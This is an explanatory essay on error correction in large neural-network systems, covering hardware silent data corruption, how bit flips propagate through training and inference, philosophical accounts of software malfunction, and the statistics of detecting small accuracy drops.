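# Error correction in large neural-network systems: what counts as a malfunction, and whether every malfunction can be corrected

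## What is a large neural-network system made of, and how do engineers describe its failures?

Error correction means adding redundancy (extra copies, computation or check data) so that people or machines can detect mistakes and undo them. Engineers have long used it on stored and transmitted bits, where the correct value is whatever was originally entered. Errors are harder to correct in large neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots and automated assistants. Such a network consists of billions of numbers spread over many chips under many layers of software, and a mistake in any layer can affect an answer or an action. Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, who write on AI safety, argue that error correction has firm limits at the level of the whole system. Their critics hold that known techniques solve most of the problem. Judging between them requires knowing what the system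 consists of and what engineers mean when they say that part of it has failed.

### One request, from the agent down to the transistors

Suppose a user asks an assistant to add up last month's invoices and email the total to an accountant. The request goes to an agent, a program that passes text to a language model and acts on the model's output. If the output contains an instruction to open a spreadsheet, the agent opens it, appends the contents to the text and runs the model again. Serving software between the agent and the model groups requests from many users and assigns each group to a machine with room for it.

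The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with the input, mostly by matrix multiplication. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes how a model produces an answer. An ordinary processor cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An accelerator, a chip designed for bulk arithmetic, then processes the whole request at once, keeps the intermediate results in memory (the key-value cache) and produces the first token of the answer. The model then takes each new token as input for the next, in a loop. Using a finished model this way is called inference.

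A big model does not fit on one chip, so a software framework such as PyTorch splits the work across several. One common method cuts each layer's matrices into pieces. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) explains that operators usually keep those pieces within one node, a server with several accelerators, because the links inside a server are fast. A compiler turns the operations into instructions for the chip. Kernels, small programs that each perform one operation such as a matrix multiplication, do the arithmetic. Drivers start the kernels and move data in and out, the network carries partial results between chips, and memory holds the weights and the cache. The hardware does all of this by switching transistors on and off. Meta (2025), writing about its own data centres, warns that protection has to extend beyond the silicon to firmware,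 compilers, kernels and operating systems.

The compiler can help engineers identify faulty hardware. Chips round their results, so two healthy machines can give sums that differ in the last digits if they add the same numbers in a different order. Ma and colleagues removed this ambiguity with a compiler that fixes the order of the instructions. Their fifteen healthy nodes then gave identical results, so any difference on a suspect node had to come from its hardware. The healthy nodes supplied what engineers call a reference run, which is the same computation on equipment they trust.

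Nobody writes the weights by hand; training finds them. In each training step the model predicts the next token at many places in a batch of text, and a number called the loss measures how bad the predictions were (the forward pass). The backward pass computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight changed a little. An optimizer then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form:

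new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Large training runs use many copies of the model, called replicas. Each replica processes different text, and the system averages their gradients before every update so that all replicas keep the same weights.

### Faults, errors and failures

The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, which distinguishes three words that people often use interchangeably. A fault is a cause of trouble, such as a defective circuit or a bug. An error is the wrong internal state that a fault produces. A failure happens when the service a system delivers departs from correct service.

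A fault doesn't always cause an error, and an error doesn't always cause a failure. A fault can lie dormant. Ma and colleagues studied fifteen nodes that had failed tests for wrong results, and three of them produced no wrong values in one of the training experiments. An error can disappear if something overwrites the bad value or nothing ever uses it.

Every component is itself a system that serves others, and this turns the three terms into a chain. When a component fails, the part that depends on it receives a fault from outside. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, labels the links: activation leads from fault to error, propagation from error to failure, and causation from failure to the next fault. In the invoice example the chain might run like this:

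| Part | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier circuit | A weak transistor | A wrong bit in a product | The circuit delivers a wrong product |
| Kernel | The wrong product | A wrong number in the output matrix | The kernel delivers a wrong matrix |
| Model run | The wrong matrix | Distorted scores for the next token | The model outputs a wrong digit |
| Agent | The wrong digit | A wrong total in the draft email | The accountant receives a wrong total |

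Whether the multiplier's wrong result is a fault or a failure therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The chip's maker would call it a failure. The company that runs the assistant would call it a fault in a low-level component, and would say the assistant has failed only once the email goes out. Avižienis and colleagues also judge failure by what the system is for, which a written specification may describe badly, so they accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". A multiplier's failures are not disputable, because arithmetic determines the correct result.

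### Following one wrong multiplication

A small error can spread furthest during training. Suppose a circuit flips one bit in a gradient value of 0.001. Many training runs store such values in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and seven for the fraction (its digits). Flipping a fraction bit changes the value by at most half, but flipping an exponent bit can change it far more. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that if exponent bit *j*, counting from zero, flips from 0 to 1, the value is multiplied by 2^(2^*j*), and if it flips from 1 to 0, the value is divided by the same factor. The exponent bits of 0.001 are 01110101, so flipping bit 3 turns the value into 0.256, and flipping bit 7, the highest, turns it into about 3.4 × 10^35.

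Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in the inputs of matrix-multiply instructions while training a model of 60 million weights. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Flipping some of these bits raised the loss, and flipping the higher ones produced NaN ("not a number"), a marker for an undefined result that spreads through every calculation it enters.

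The wrong value is now in a tensor, the array of numbers that kernels pass along, and from there it enters the gradient. Averaging the gradient over replicas shrinks the error but spreads it to all of them. If 999 replicas correctly send 0.001 for some weight and one sends 0.256, the average is about 0.00126, a quarter too high, and every replica applies it. If the wrong value is 3.4 × 10^35, the average is still about 3.4 × 10^32.

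Most training runs have a further safeguard called gradient clipping, which scales the whole gradient down whenever its overall size exceeds a limit. In the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, it masked most of the severe damage. But if an entry is large enough, its square overflows to infinity when the overall size is computed. The scaling factor is then the limit divided by infinity, which is zero, so clipping sets the entire gradient to zero. The optimizer still updates the weights using momentum from earlier steps, but in a run with many replicas, the work of all of them on that step would be lost. Altenbernd and colleagues inferred this last consequence rather than observing it, because they worked on a single accelerator.

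An error that survives all this changes the weights, and every later training step builds on the changed weights. The size of the lasting effect is less clear, particularly for faults in the forward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues found that these had little influence on later learning. Xia and colleagues found that faults in the query and key values, which determine how much each token attends to the others, barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest deviation by the end of training. The two results may be compatible, because the studies differed in how much their fault-free runs varied. Altenbernd and colleagues judged the loss against a spread of about 0.006 between fault-free runs with different starting points, whereas the fault-free runs of Xia and colleagues differed by less than 0.0005. An effect that was clear in the second study could therefore be too small to detect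 in the first. On real faulty nodes, Ma and colleagues also saw the weights drift away from the reference run while the training loss stayed much the same.

The error may instead arise during inference, even when the weights are correct. The model ends each pass with a score for every possible token, and in the simplest setting the software picks the token with the highest score. If the correct digit leads by a wide margin, a small disturbance changes the scores but not the choice, and the error is masked. If the choice does change, the wrong digit is fed back as input, and the model generates every later token from text that contains the mistake.

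A fault's location also affects how much it lowers accuracy. Huang and colleagues injected faults into Phi, a small Microsoft model with 32 successive blocks of layers, and tested it on school science questions. The model scored between 81.3% and 82.2% with faults in the first 29 blocks and about 80.3% with faults in the last three, where fewer later layers remain to reduce the error. Huang and colleagues call this reduction self-correction, but it is only partial, since the model scored 85.2% without any fault.

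The agent can also mask some of the model's errors. If it uses the spreadsheet to do the addition, a mistake in the model's own arithmetic never reaches the accountant. But if the model specifies the wrong range of cells, the spreadsheet adds up the wrong cells without warning.

### How faults behave, and what engineers can do about them

Hardware engineers sort faults by how long they last. A transient fault happens once, for instance when radiation upsets a circuit. An intermittent fault comes and goes with temperature, workload or supply voltage, and a permanent fault stays until someone replaces the part. (Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, to include software bugs that nobody can reproduce at will.) Different types of fault need different remedies. Running a calculation twice exposes a transient fault, since the same error is unlikely to recur, but a chip with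 a permanent defect may give the same wrong result both times.

The effect of a fault also depends on how long the resulting error lasts. Huang and colleagues compared a wrong intermediate result, which affects one pass through the model, with a flipped bit in a stored weight, which affects every later pass. On a set of programming problems, their three models scored an average of 42.4% with no fault. When the fault occurred while the model was processing the request, the average was 40.2% with the wrong intermediate result and 38.2% with the flipped bit.

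Parts also differ in how they fail. A part that stops is the easy case, because a routine health check will find it. A part that keeps running but delivers wrong results without any alarm is worse, and engineers call this silent data corruption (SDC). The hardest case is a Byzantine fault, in which a part gives different information to different neighbours. For example, a node might send the correct average gradient to one replica and a corrupted one to another. Both values would look plausible, and the mismatch would show only if the replicas compared the values they received.

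Engineers handle these failures through detection, correction and recovery, and it is easy to assume a system has one of these when it has only another. Error-correcting memory, for example, stores a few check bits with the data. The usual kind can repair one flipped bit and can detect two but not repair them. It may miss three or more. It protects only what is in memory, so, as Altenbernd and colleagues point out, it cannot help when the chip computes a wrong result and then stores it correctly.

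Engineers can also detect errors by running copies of a whole computation. If two copies disagree, there is an error, but the disagreement doesn't show which copy is wrong. With three copies, two that agree can outvote the third. INTERSECT's *N-Modular Redundancy*, a design guide for networked scientific instruments, states that the method requires outputs that can be compared and a deterministic system, in which the same input always leads to the same result.

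Operators can recover from an error without knowing the correct value by returning the system to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and continuing from there. This does not remove the fault, and Meta notes that a training run restarted with the faulty node still in place will eventually fail again. Returning to a checkpoint also does not help if the error was already in the weights when the system saved it. Avižienis and colleagues call the effectiveness of any such technique its coverage. A coverage figure always refers to a class of faults the designers considered, and other faults may occur in operation.

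These faults are pressing because large systems have so many nodes. If each node has a probability *p* of being faulty, independently of the others, a job on *n* nodes includes at least one faulty node with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1%, close to the one silent fault per thousand devices that Meta reports, this probability is about 10% for 100 nodes and about 86% for 2,000. Independence is a simplification, since a bad production batch would put several faulty nodes into some jobs and none into others. Still, a single faulty node can affect a whole training job, because its gradients enter the average that every replica uses. A single inference request uses few chips and will usually avoid the faulty one, but a faulty chip that stays in service can affect thousands of users.

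In the discussion of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, Ellen argues that success at one layer of a system gives engineers little guidance on how to find and fix errors at the layer above, and that the word "error" becomes more ambiguous at higher layers. Ellen accepts that engineers can correct bits with high confidence, and that backups work well in aviation, where the code does not keep changing. A reference run shows whether a multiplier has made an error, but it is unclear how completely anyone can define the possible errors of a large neural network running on that hardware, let alone correct them.

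## When does a neural network malfunction, and when is it merely wrong?

Suppose the user with the invoices now asks the assistant when the company's tax return is due. The model answers "31 March" without expressing doubt, but the correct date is 31 January. Engineers test the chips and find them sound, and the software runs as its programmers wrote it. Whether the system has also malfunctioned, rather than only given a wrong answer, depends on which standard we judge the answer by, and there are at least five.

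### Five standards for one false answer

An engineer who does a reference run on trusted equipment also gets "31 March", so by this standard there was no malfunction. A reference run is a good way to find broken hardware because the engineer only has to check whether two outputs match, and doesn't need to know anything about tax. This is harder with ordinary serving software, which can give slightly different results from run to run even on healthy machines. But this standard can lead to odd conclusions. If a faulty chip changed "31 March" to the correct date, "31 January", the engineer would have to record a malfunction and restore the wrong date.

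In computer science, the usual standard is a written specification, a list of what the system has to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, one corrects a system when it doesn't match its specification, whereas one corrects a description when it doesn't match the system. Whether the tax answer was a malfunction therefore depends on what the developer wrote down. A specification might require only that the program load certain weights, do certain multiplications and pick the token with the highest score. The assistant met that specification. If the developer promised 90% correct answers on a certain test, one false answer doesn't show whether the developer kept the promise. If the developer promised that every factual answer would be true, the assistant broke the promise, but it is hard to see how anyone could keep it for a general-purpose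 chatbot.

One can also judge malfunction by intention. The user wanted the right date and didn't get it, so from the user's side the assistant malfunctioned. The developer presumably wanted true answers too, but might say that nobody built the assistant to give tax advice. This kind of defence has some merit. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, point out that a telephone that makes a poor doorstop is not a defective doorstop, because it isn't a doorstop. But they apply this only to uses that the designer didn't intend and common usage doesn't sanction, and asking chatbots factual questions is a very common use.

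Another standard is the system's own usual rate of mistakes. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a cheap dart gun that often misses but isn't defective as long as it hits its target as often as other guns of its type. Similarly, if the assistant normally gets one factual question in ten wrong, its operators should expect an occasional answer like "31 March". Only a rise in the error rate would count as a malfunction, and a single answer can't show a rise.

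Finally, one can judge an answer by whether it does harm. The answer does harm if the user files the return two months late and pays a penalty, but not if the accountant notices the mistake first. Two identical answers can therefore be judged differently because of what happens after the system has finished its work.

| Standard | Compare the answer with | Did the assistant malfunction? |
|---|---|---|
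| Reference run | The same computation on trusted equipment | No |
| Written specification | The developer's stated requirements | No if they cover only the program; yes if they require every answer to be true; undecided if they set an accuracy rate |
| Intention | What the user or the designer wanted | Yes for the user; probably yes for the designer |
| Usual rate of mistakes | The system's past accuracy | Undecided from one answer |
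| Safety | The harm that follows | Yes if the user acts on it and suffers a loss; otherwise no |

### Can one settle the matter by examining the machine?

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that however closely engineers study a machine, they can't identify its malfunctions without choosing a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes his 1982 book, *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, as setting out a sceptical challenge to the idea that there are facts about what words mean. According to Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, Kripke hints in a footnote to the book at a version of the argument that applies to machines, which he developed in unpublished lectures.

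Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, explains the argument with a device that the computer scientist Edward Stabler invented to try to refute it. The device is little more than a wire. Voltage pulses go in at one end, and the same number come out at the other. Stabler took the wire to compute the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. Suppose the wire can carry at most ten pulses and outputs nothing if it receives more. One could say that it computes identity and breaks down above ten, or that it works perfectly and computes a different function, "quidentity", which returns the same number up to ten and zero above ten.

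Both descriptions fit everything the wire does. Ramos-Díaz imagines taking the wire, physically unchanged, to a planet where quidentity is the ordinary function and the inhabitants consider it an excellent quidentity device. No measurement of the wire would prove them wrong. The same problem arises for every physical machine, because machines are finite while functions such as identity or addition cover infinitely many numbers. A machine's behaviour therefore always fits more than one function, and an output that is an error under one function may be correct under another.

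Stabler replies that if the conductor works as it should and nothing interferes, the laws of physics guarantee that the number of pulses coming out equals the number going in, however large it is. On this view the wire's physical nature makes it an identity device, and its lack of output above ten pulses is a limitation or a breakdown. Ramos-Díaz objects that this reasoning is circular, because one has to know the wire's function before one can say what "works as it should" means. The objection seems right. Physics may explain why the wire overheats above ten pulses, but not whether overheating is a malfunction, since a fuse that overheats and melts at the right current is working as it should.

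According to Ramos-Díaz, Kripke held that a machine has a definite function only because its designers intended one. This is enough for a multiplier circuit, which is documented as multiplying, but only partly enough for a neural network. Suppose a network adds numbers of up to ten digits correctly but gets longer ones wrong. Its developers wanted it to add, so the wrong sums count as errors. However, they never decided how its weights should produce a sum, so their intentions determine what the final answer should be but not what any of the internal steps should have been.

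### Which level is at fault?

If a standard has to come from outside the machine, it matters where people set it. *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) classifies the ways a computation can go wrong by level of abstraction, meaning how much detail is used to describe the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six such levels: what people want, the specification, the algorithm, the program text, the machine code and the physical execution. Each level sets the standard for the one below. For instance, the algorithm is correct if it meets the specification, and the program text is correct if it carries out the algorithm.

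Fresco and Primiero use "error" to cover more than a wrong internal state, and they distinguish three kinds. An error is conceptual if the requirements contradict one another, as when a client wants every message stored forever and also deleted after a month. It is material if one level doesn't do what the level above it requires, as when a sorting algorithm leaves some lists unsorted. It is performable if the hardware breaks down while executing a correct program. Alan Turing drew a simpler distinction in 1950, between errors of functioning, in which the machine doesn't carry out its instructions, and errors of conclusion, in which it carries them out and still gets the wrong result.

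The tax answer is an error of conclusion, but the finer classification doesn't help much in locating it. The error isn't performable, because the hardware was sound, and it isn't conceptual, because nothing in "answer questions truthfully" is contradictory. That leaves a material error, which an engineer would look for at a level that fails to carry out the level above. But the program that runs the network does carry out its algorithm, which is to multiply the network's matrices and choose a token. There is no separate algorithm for tax deadlines to check against the tax code.

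Floridi and colleagues ask whether software can malfunction at all. They distinguish two ways an artefact can go wrong. It dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type, like a worn windscreen wiper that leaves streaks. It misfunctions if it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect. Their example is a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats enough to burn the photographer.

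Some argue that a copy of a program can't dysfunction. Apart from differences in hardware, all copies do the same thing, so no copy can be worse than the others. Suppose a programmer wants to multiply *x* and *y* but types a plus sign by mistake. Every copy then adds correctly, and the mistake is the programmer's. If a scratch on a disc corrupts an instruction, the fault is in the disc, and if a compiler translates a correct program wrongly, the fault is in the compiler.

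A copy can't misfunction for much the same reason. In 2008 a patch for the online game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as one that the operating system needed to start, and several thousand computers would no longer start. Any other copy of the patch would have done the same. Floridi and colleagues allow that only a whole design can misfunction, and only in comparison with other designs. For example, a word processor misfunctions if it restarts whenever someone indents Arabic text and a comparable word processor doesn't.

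On this account the assistant's copy of the model is not defective, since every other copy would also answer "31 March". Whether the model's design is at fault depends on whether the falsehood was avoidable. Floridi and colleagues count a side effect as avoidable only if there is an alternative that is about as useful and that people can have without extraordinary effort. They don't call a petrol car defective for polluting, but they expect that people may come to see pollution as a misfunction as clean cars become common. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never states a wrong date, but it is no use as an alternative. If a rival model gives the right date and is otherwise just as good, the false answer becomes a misfunction, even though nothing about the original model has changed. (This treats truth as a constraint on how the assistant does its job. If giving true answers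 is the job itself, the design simply fails at it.)

Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, extends the argument to hardware. An AND gate should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If its sensitivity changes so that it outputs 1 when either input is 1, it has become an OR gate. Dewhurst accepts that the hardware has malfunctioned, but argues that it hasn't miscomputed, because it computes correctly according to its new structure. He thinks people can still use the word "miscomputation" informally. But if a machine always computes correctly by the standard of its present structure, that standard is useless for error correction, because no output would ever count as an error.

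Other philosophers keep the notion of miscomputation and judge it by several standards. Dewhurst starts from Gualtiero Piccinini's theory of computation. He reports that Piccinini recognises miscomputation relative to the designer's intentions, the blueprint and what the factory actually built, as well as miscomputation caused by bad programming or incorrect use. A system can meet some of these standards and fail others, as the assistant did.

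In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) reply directly to the claim that software cannot malfunction. They observe that this claim would make software engineers responsible for far more than the makers of other artefacts are. They also argue that it assumes that software is self-contained and determines the behaviour of whatever machine runs it. Neither is true of modern software and computer architectures, and they conclude that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have foreseen it. This seems particularly persuasive for large neural networks, because an assistant's behaviour depends on its weights together with libraries, compilers and serving software from several organisations, and two installations of "the same" model may differ in any of these. But Floridi and colleagues are still right that repairing or replacing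 one copy won't help if every copy gives the same wrong answer.

### Why training makes the line harder to draw

An auditor can find the line in a conventional payroll program that calculates tax and compare it with the law. A trained network has no such line, and because training found the weights, nobody can look at a weight of 0.013 and say it should have been 0.014. If a hardware fault changes a weight, comparing it with a saved copy will reveal the change, but only as a difference from what training produced. A second training run from another random starting point would give different weights and perhaps equally good answers, and neither set of weights would be the correct one.

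Developers of neural networks also expect mistakes from the outset. *Loss* (Campolo, 2025) traces how machine learning turned error into a tool for improving models, and quotes a well-known paper on a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's first choice was wrong for 37.5% of the test images, and the right category was missing from its top five choices for 17%. The researchers correctly presented this as a considerable improvement on earlier work. A multiplier that was wrong 37.5% of the time would be discarded as faulty, but the image network could have a high error rate while working as planned, so one misclassified photograph is not evidence of a malfunction.

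Campolo also contrasts this idea of error with an older one. Astronomers measuring a star's position had many measurements but did not know the true value. In machine learning, developers start with known pairs of inputs and desired outputs, so the error on those examples can be calculated exactly. But people use the model on other inputs, and nobody has recorded the desired output for most of these. Without a desired output, as when the user asks about the tax return, the loss cannot be calculated.

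Developers therefore use a test set, a collection of questions with agreed answers that they keep out of the training data. They use the score as an imperfect measure of how well the whole system serves its purpose. The test may contain few questions of the kind that users ask, and if its answer key has a wrong date, a model that gives the right one loses a mark. The score can also stay the same while the system changes internally, much as Ma and colleagues saw weights drift away from the reference run with little change in the training loss.

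Even a more complete specification can be faulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a phone app that blocks calls from call centres. Its specification is to keep a list of their numbers, update the list every few days and reject calls from those numbers. If a call centre gets a new number the day after an update, the app lets the call through, exactly as specified, and the user is annoyed. In such cases the specification needs correcting. Engineers also revise specifications that turn out to be too expensive to meet or to conflict with the laws of physics. Checking a specification against what people want is harder than checking a program against a specification, because it would require access to what is in their minds. A specification may also have to satisfy more than one group of people. Privacy law, for example, limits what an assistant may reveal about a customer whether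 or not the developer wrote that limit down.

Something similar can happen in training. Suppose a developer trains the assistant to give answers that human raters prefer, and the raters favor confident answers over hesitant ones without looking up the dates. The model might then learn to state "31 March" firmly even when its scores for several dates are nearly equal. Training would have met the developer's standard, but the standard itself would be mistaken. Error correction that restored the model to its trained state would preserve the problem.

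### How many answers does it take to notice a decline?

One advantage of judging a system against its usual rate of mistakes is that nobody needs to know what any weight should be. An operator marks a group of answers from before a suspected change and another from after it, then compares their accuracy. But the accuracy can also differ by chance, because even an unchanged model will score a little differently on different questions.

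Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 89%. A common choice is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, counting apparent rises as well as falls (5% two-sided significance), and to require an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real (80% power). These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. For two independent groups of equal size, the standard formula gives:

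answers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.11) / (0.90 − 0.89)²

= 7.84 × 0.1879 / 0.0001 ≈ 14,700

The second bracket measures how much individual answers vary between right and wrong, and the division by the squared difference is what makes the number so large. With only 1,000 answers in each group, chance alone typically moves the difference between the two scores by about 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the fall the operator is looking for. Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of answers:

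| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 680 |
| 89% | about 14,700 |
| 89.5% | about 58,000 |
| 89.99% | about 141 million |

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 89.99% means that a fault turns one in every 10,000 answers from right to wrong. A service with a hundred million requests a day would give 10,000 additional wrong answers daily, and no realistic accuracy test would reveal the fault. If a healthy system's outputs are exactly repeatable, the operator can detect the fault much more easily by comparing each output with that of a reference run, which requires no answer key. Comparing about 30,000 requests would give a 95% chance of catching at least one answer that the fault made wrong.

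Operators can also use fewer questions if they put the same ones to the model before and after the change, because they then need to look only at the questions whose result differs. The size of the reduction depends on how many answers change in each direction. If 5% of the answers go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right, accuracy again falls by one point, and about 7,100 questions are enough. If 1% go from right to wrong and none improve, fewer than 800 are enough.

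A severe malfunction that affects only one kind of question may also barely change the average. Suppose tax deadlines make up 1% of the test, and the model goes from getting 90% of them right to getting every one wrong. Its overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, so with independent groups the operator would need even more than 14,700 answers to detect the drop. A dozen questions about tax deadlines would be enough to reveal the problem, but the operator would think to ask them only if they already suspected a problem with tax deadlines.

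Testing more often produces more false alarms. An operator who runs the test every day with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time should expect about 18 false alarms a year from a model that hasn't changed. Lowering the risk to 0.1% cuts this to roughly one every three years, but the number of answers needed to detect a fall from 90% to 89% then rises to about 32,000 in each group.

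## How often does hardware compute wrong results, and what happens to the model?

Accuracy tests are not sensitive enough to show how often chips miscalculate, so the figures come from engineers who tested the machines themselves. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021), among the first of these reports, describes how Facebook's engineers ran a large set of tests on hundreds of thousands of machines to find processors that returned wrong results without reporting an error. The wrong results showed up as problems in applications, and tracing them to a chip could take months. *Cores that don't count*, by Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google, described similar defects the same year. According to Ma and colleagues, both teams traced the errors to particular defective chips that miscalculated at certain temperatures or levels of use.

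The best-known figures for AI training come from Google's report on Gemini (first published in December 2023) and Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024). Google estimated that an SDC event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs (the most common kind of accelerator) and attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to SDC. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that these were 1.4% of unexpected interruptions, which implies about 430 interruptions in all, or one every three hours.

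The count of six interruptions out of 430 leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for such errors by adding a checker to training jobs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In 35 million GPU-hours, the checker caught 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three of the 18 incidents showed up as training failures.

That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. A single GPU would run for about 220 years between incidents, but a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one roughly every eight days, which fits Google's estimate, and a job on 100,000 would have more than one a day. At ByteDance's rate, the Llama 3 run would have had about eleven incidents rather than six. The clusters were different and the counts are small, so this doesn't prove that Meta missed any. ByteDance's count is probably a little low, because the checker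 sampled only some of the calculations, and engineers later found another faulty GPU whose error was outside the part of the model the checker covered.

The errors are also unevenly distributed, which the average doesn't show. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same GPUs, seconds to days later. As the engineers removed faulty GPUs, the number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second. But new faults keep appearing. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that only a quarter of the faults had appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after around a year of use. The chips' vendor blames electrical stress, which gradually changes the resistance of the circuits. Defective chips also get past manufacturers' tests at least ten times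 as often as the industry's targets allow, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025).

Even when engineers know a GPU is faulty, its errors may be hard to reproduce. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs computed a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on one faulty GPU, and the loss was abnormal in only one run. They also found that the same GPU made mistakes in matrix multiplication only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, so a test using inputs outside those ranges would have missed the fault.

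Engineers may also mistake a hardware fault for a software bug. In one case that Zheng and colleagues describe, the model sent each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and the software counted the tokens going to each one in order to reserve memory. A GPU silently corrupted one of the numbers involved. The program crashed some lines later, where the sizes no longer matched, and the error message pointed to correct code. Zheng and colleagues say that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug in such cases.

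### The same training run on a faulty and a healthy machine

Ma and colleagues measured how hardware errors affect a model on their fifteen faulty nodes, which a cloud provider had withdrawn from production. Some of these nodes had started to fail only after use in training. The researchers paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, using the healthy node's run as the reference.

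A wrong value early in a calculation changes everything that follows, so comparing the two models at the end would not show how much damage the hardware did at each point. To isolate single calculations, Ma and colleagues compared the two machines after every submodule. (Each layer of the model has two, an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.) They then overwrote the faulty node's output with the healthy node's, so that the next submodule started from correct values. This gave them the mismatch frequency:

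mismatch frequency = number of output values that differ / total number of output values

Averaged over layers and training steps, the share of wrong values in the forward pass through attention was 2.9% on the worst node, Node 11, and 0.5% on Node 10. On every other node it was below one in 50,000. But at the worst moment on Node 9, the wrong values in this pass were off by an average of 119 times the correct value. Errors came in bursts, with long periods in which a node made none.

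These frequencies are probably too low. Stopping to compare results after every submodule left the chips less busy, and busy chips seem to produce more errors. Node 14 hardly ever produced a wrong result in this experiment, but when Ma and colleagues compared the machines only once per training step, its gradient was wrong at every step.

That second experiment measured the damage to a whole training step. Both nodes computed a gradient and updated their weights, and then the faulty node received the healthy node's weights before the next step. Ma and colleagues divided the size of the error by the size of the correct gradient:

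noise-to-signal ratio = ‖faulty gradient − correct gradient‖ / ‖correct gradient‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. The highest ratio at any step on any node was 5.1%, again on Node 11. Nodes 1 and 14 reached 3.7%, and the other twelve stayed below 2%. A 5.1% error can turn the gradient by at most about three degrees, so the optimizer still moved the weights in nearly the right direction. The errors in individual values were much larger, but they were rare, and a gradient adds up contributions from every token in the batch.

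Finally, Ma and colleagues let each faulty node train for 2,500 steps without any correction. They pre-trained a model with the size and design of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, which means it started from random weights and learned from general text. In these runs, the weights drifted away from those of the reference run while the loss hardly differed. Node 13 matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450 and then diverged quickly. On most nodes the gap grew at a similar rate, even though some made mistakes millions of times as often as others. Ma and colleagues conclude that errors mainly start the divergence, and that training then widens it because the two models compute slightly different gradients at every step.

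Zheng and colleagues got a similar result by corrupting a training run on purpose. They changed a tenth of the values in the calculation by 1% or 10%. At first the loss differed by less than 5% from that of an undisturbed run, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

### Is a model with different weights a broken model?

To test whether the different weights were also worse, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an already trained model with 7 billion weights, on each faulty node. Fine-tuning means training a model further for a particular task. They used six sets of questions and measured how often each model's answers differed from those of the model fine-tuned on the healthy node.

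Ma and colleagues also needed to know how much two uncorrupted models normally disagree. They therefore fine-tuned one more model per task on healthy hardware, using the same examples in a different order. They changed the order by changing the seed, the starting number that the training software uses to shuffle the examples.

| Task | Accuracy, healthy node | Answers that changed with a new seed | Answers that changed on faulty nodes | Faulty nodes above the new-seed figure |
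|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 6.7% | 0 to 6.2%; 100% on Node 6 | 1 of 15 |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 56.8% | 0 to 42.2% | 0 of 15 |
| ScienceQA | 84.2% | 14.6% | 0 to 21.5% | 6 of 15 |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8% | 18.7% | 0 to 17.4% | 0 of 15 |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 5.3% | 0 to 4.1% | 0 of 15 |
| RACE | 87.5% | 10.0% | 0 to 7.0%; 100% on Node 6 | 1 of 15 |

In 28 of the 90 runs on faulty nodes, no answers changed. In another 54, some answers changed, but fewer than when a new seed reordered the data. In the other eight, the faulty hardware changed more answers than the new seed did. Six of those eight were on ScienceQA, where the comparison is fragile because it rests on a single extra run. If another seed had changed 20% of the answers, five of those six runs would not have exceeded it.

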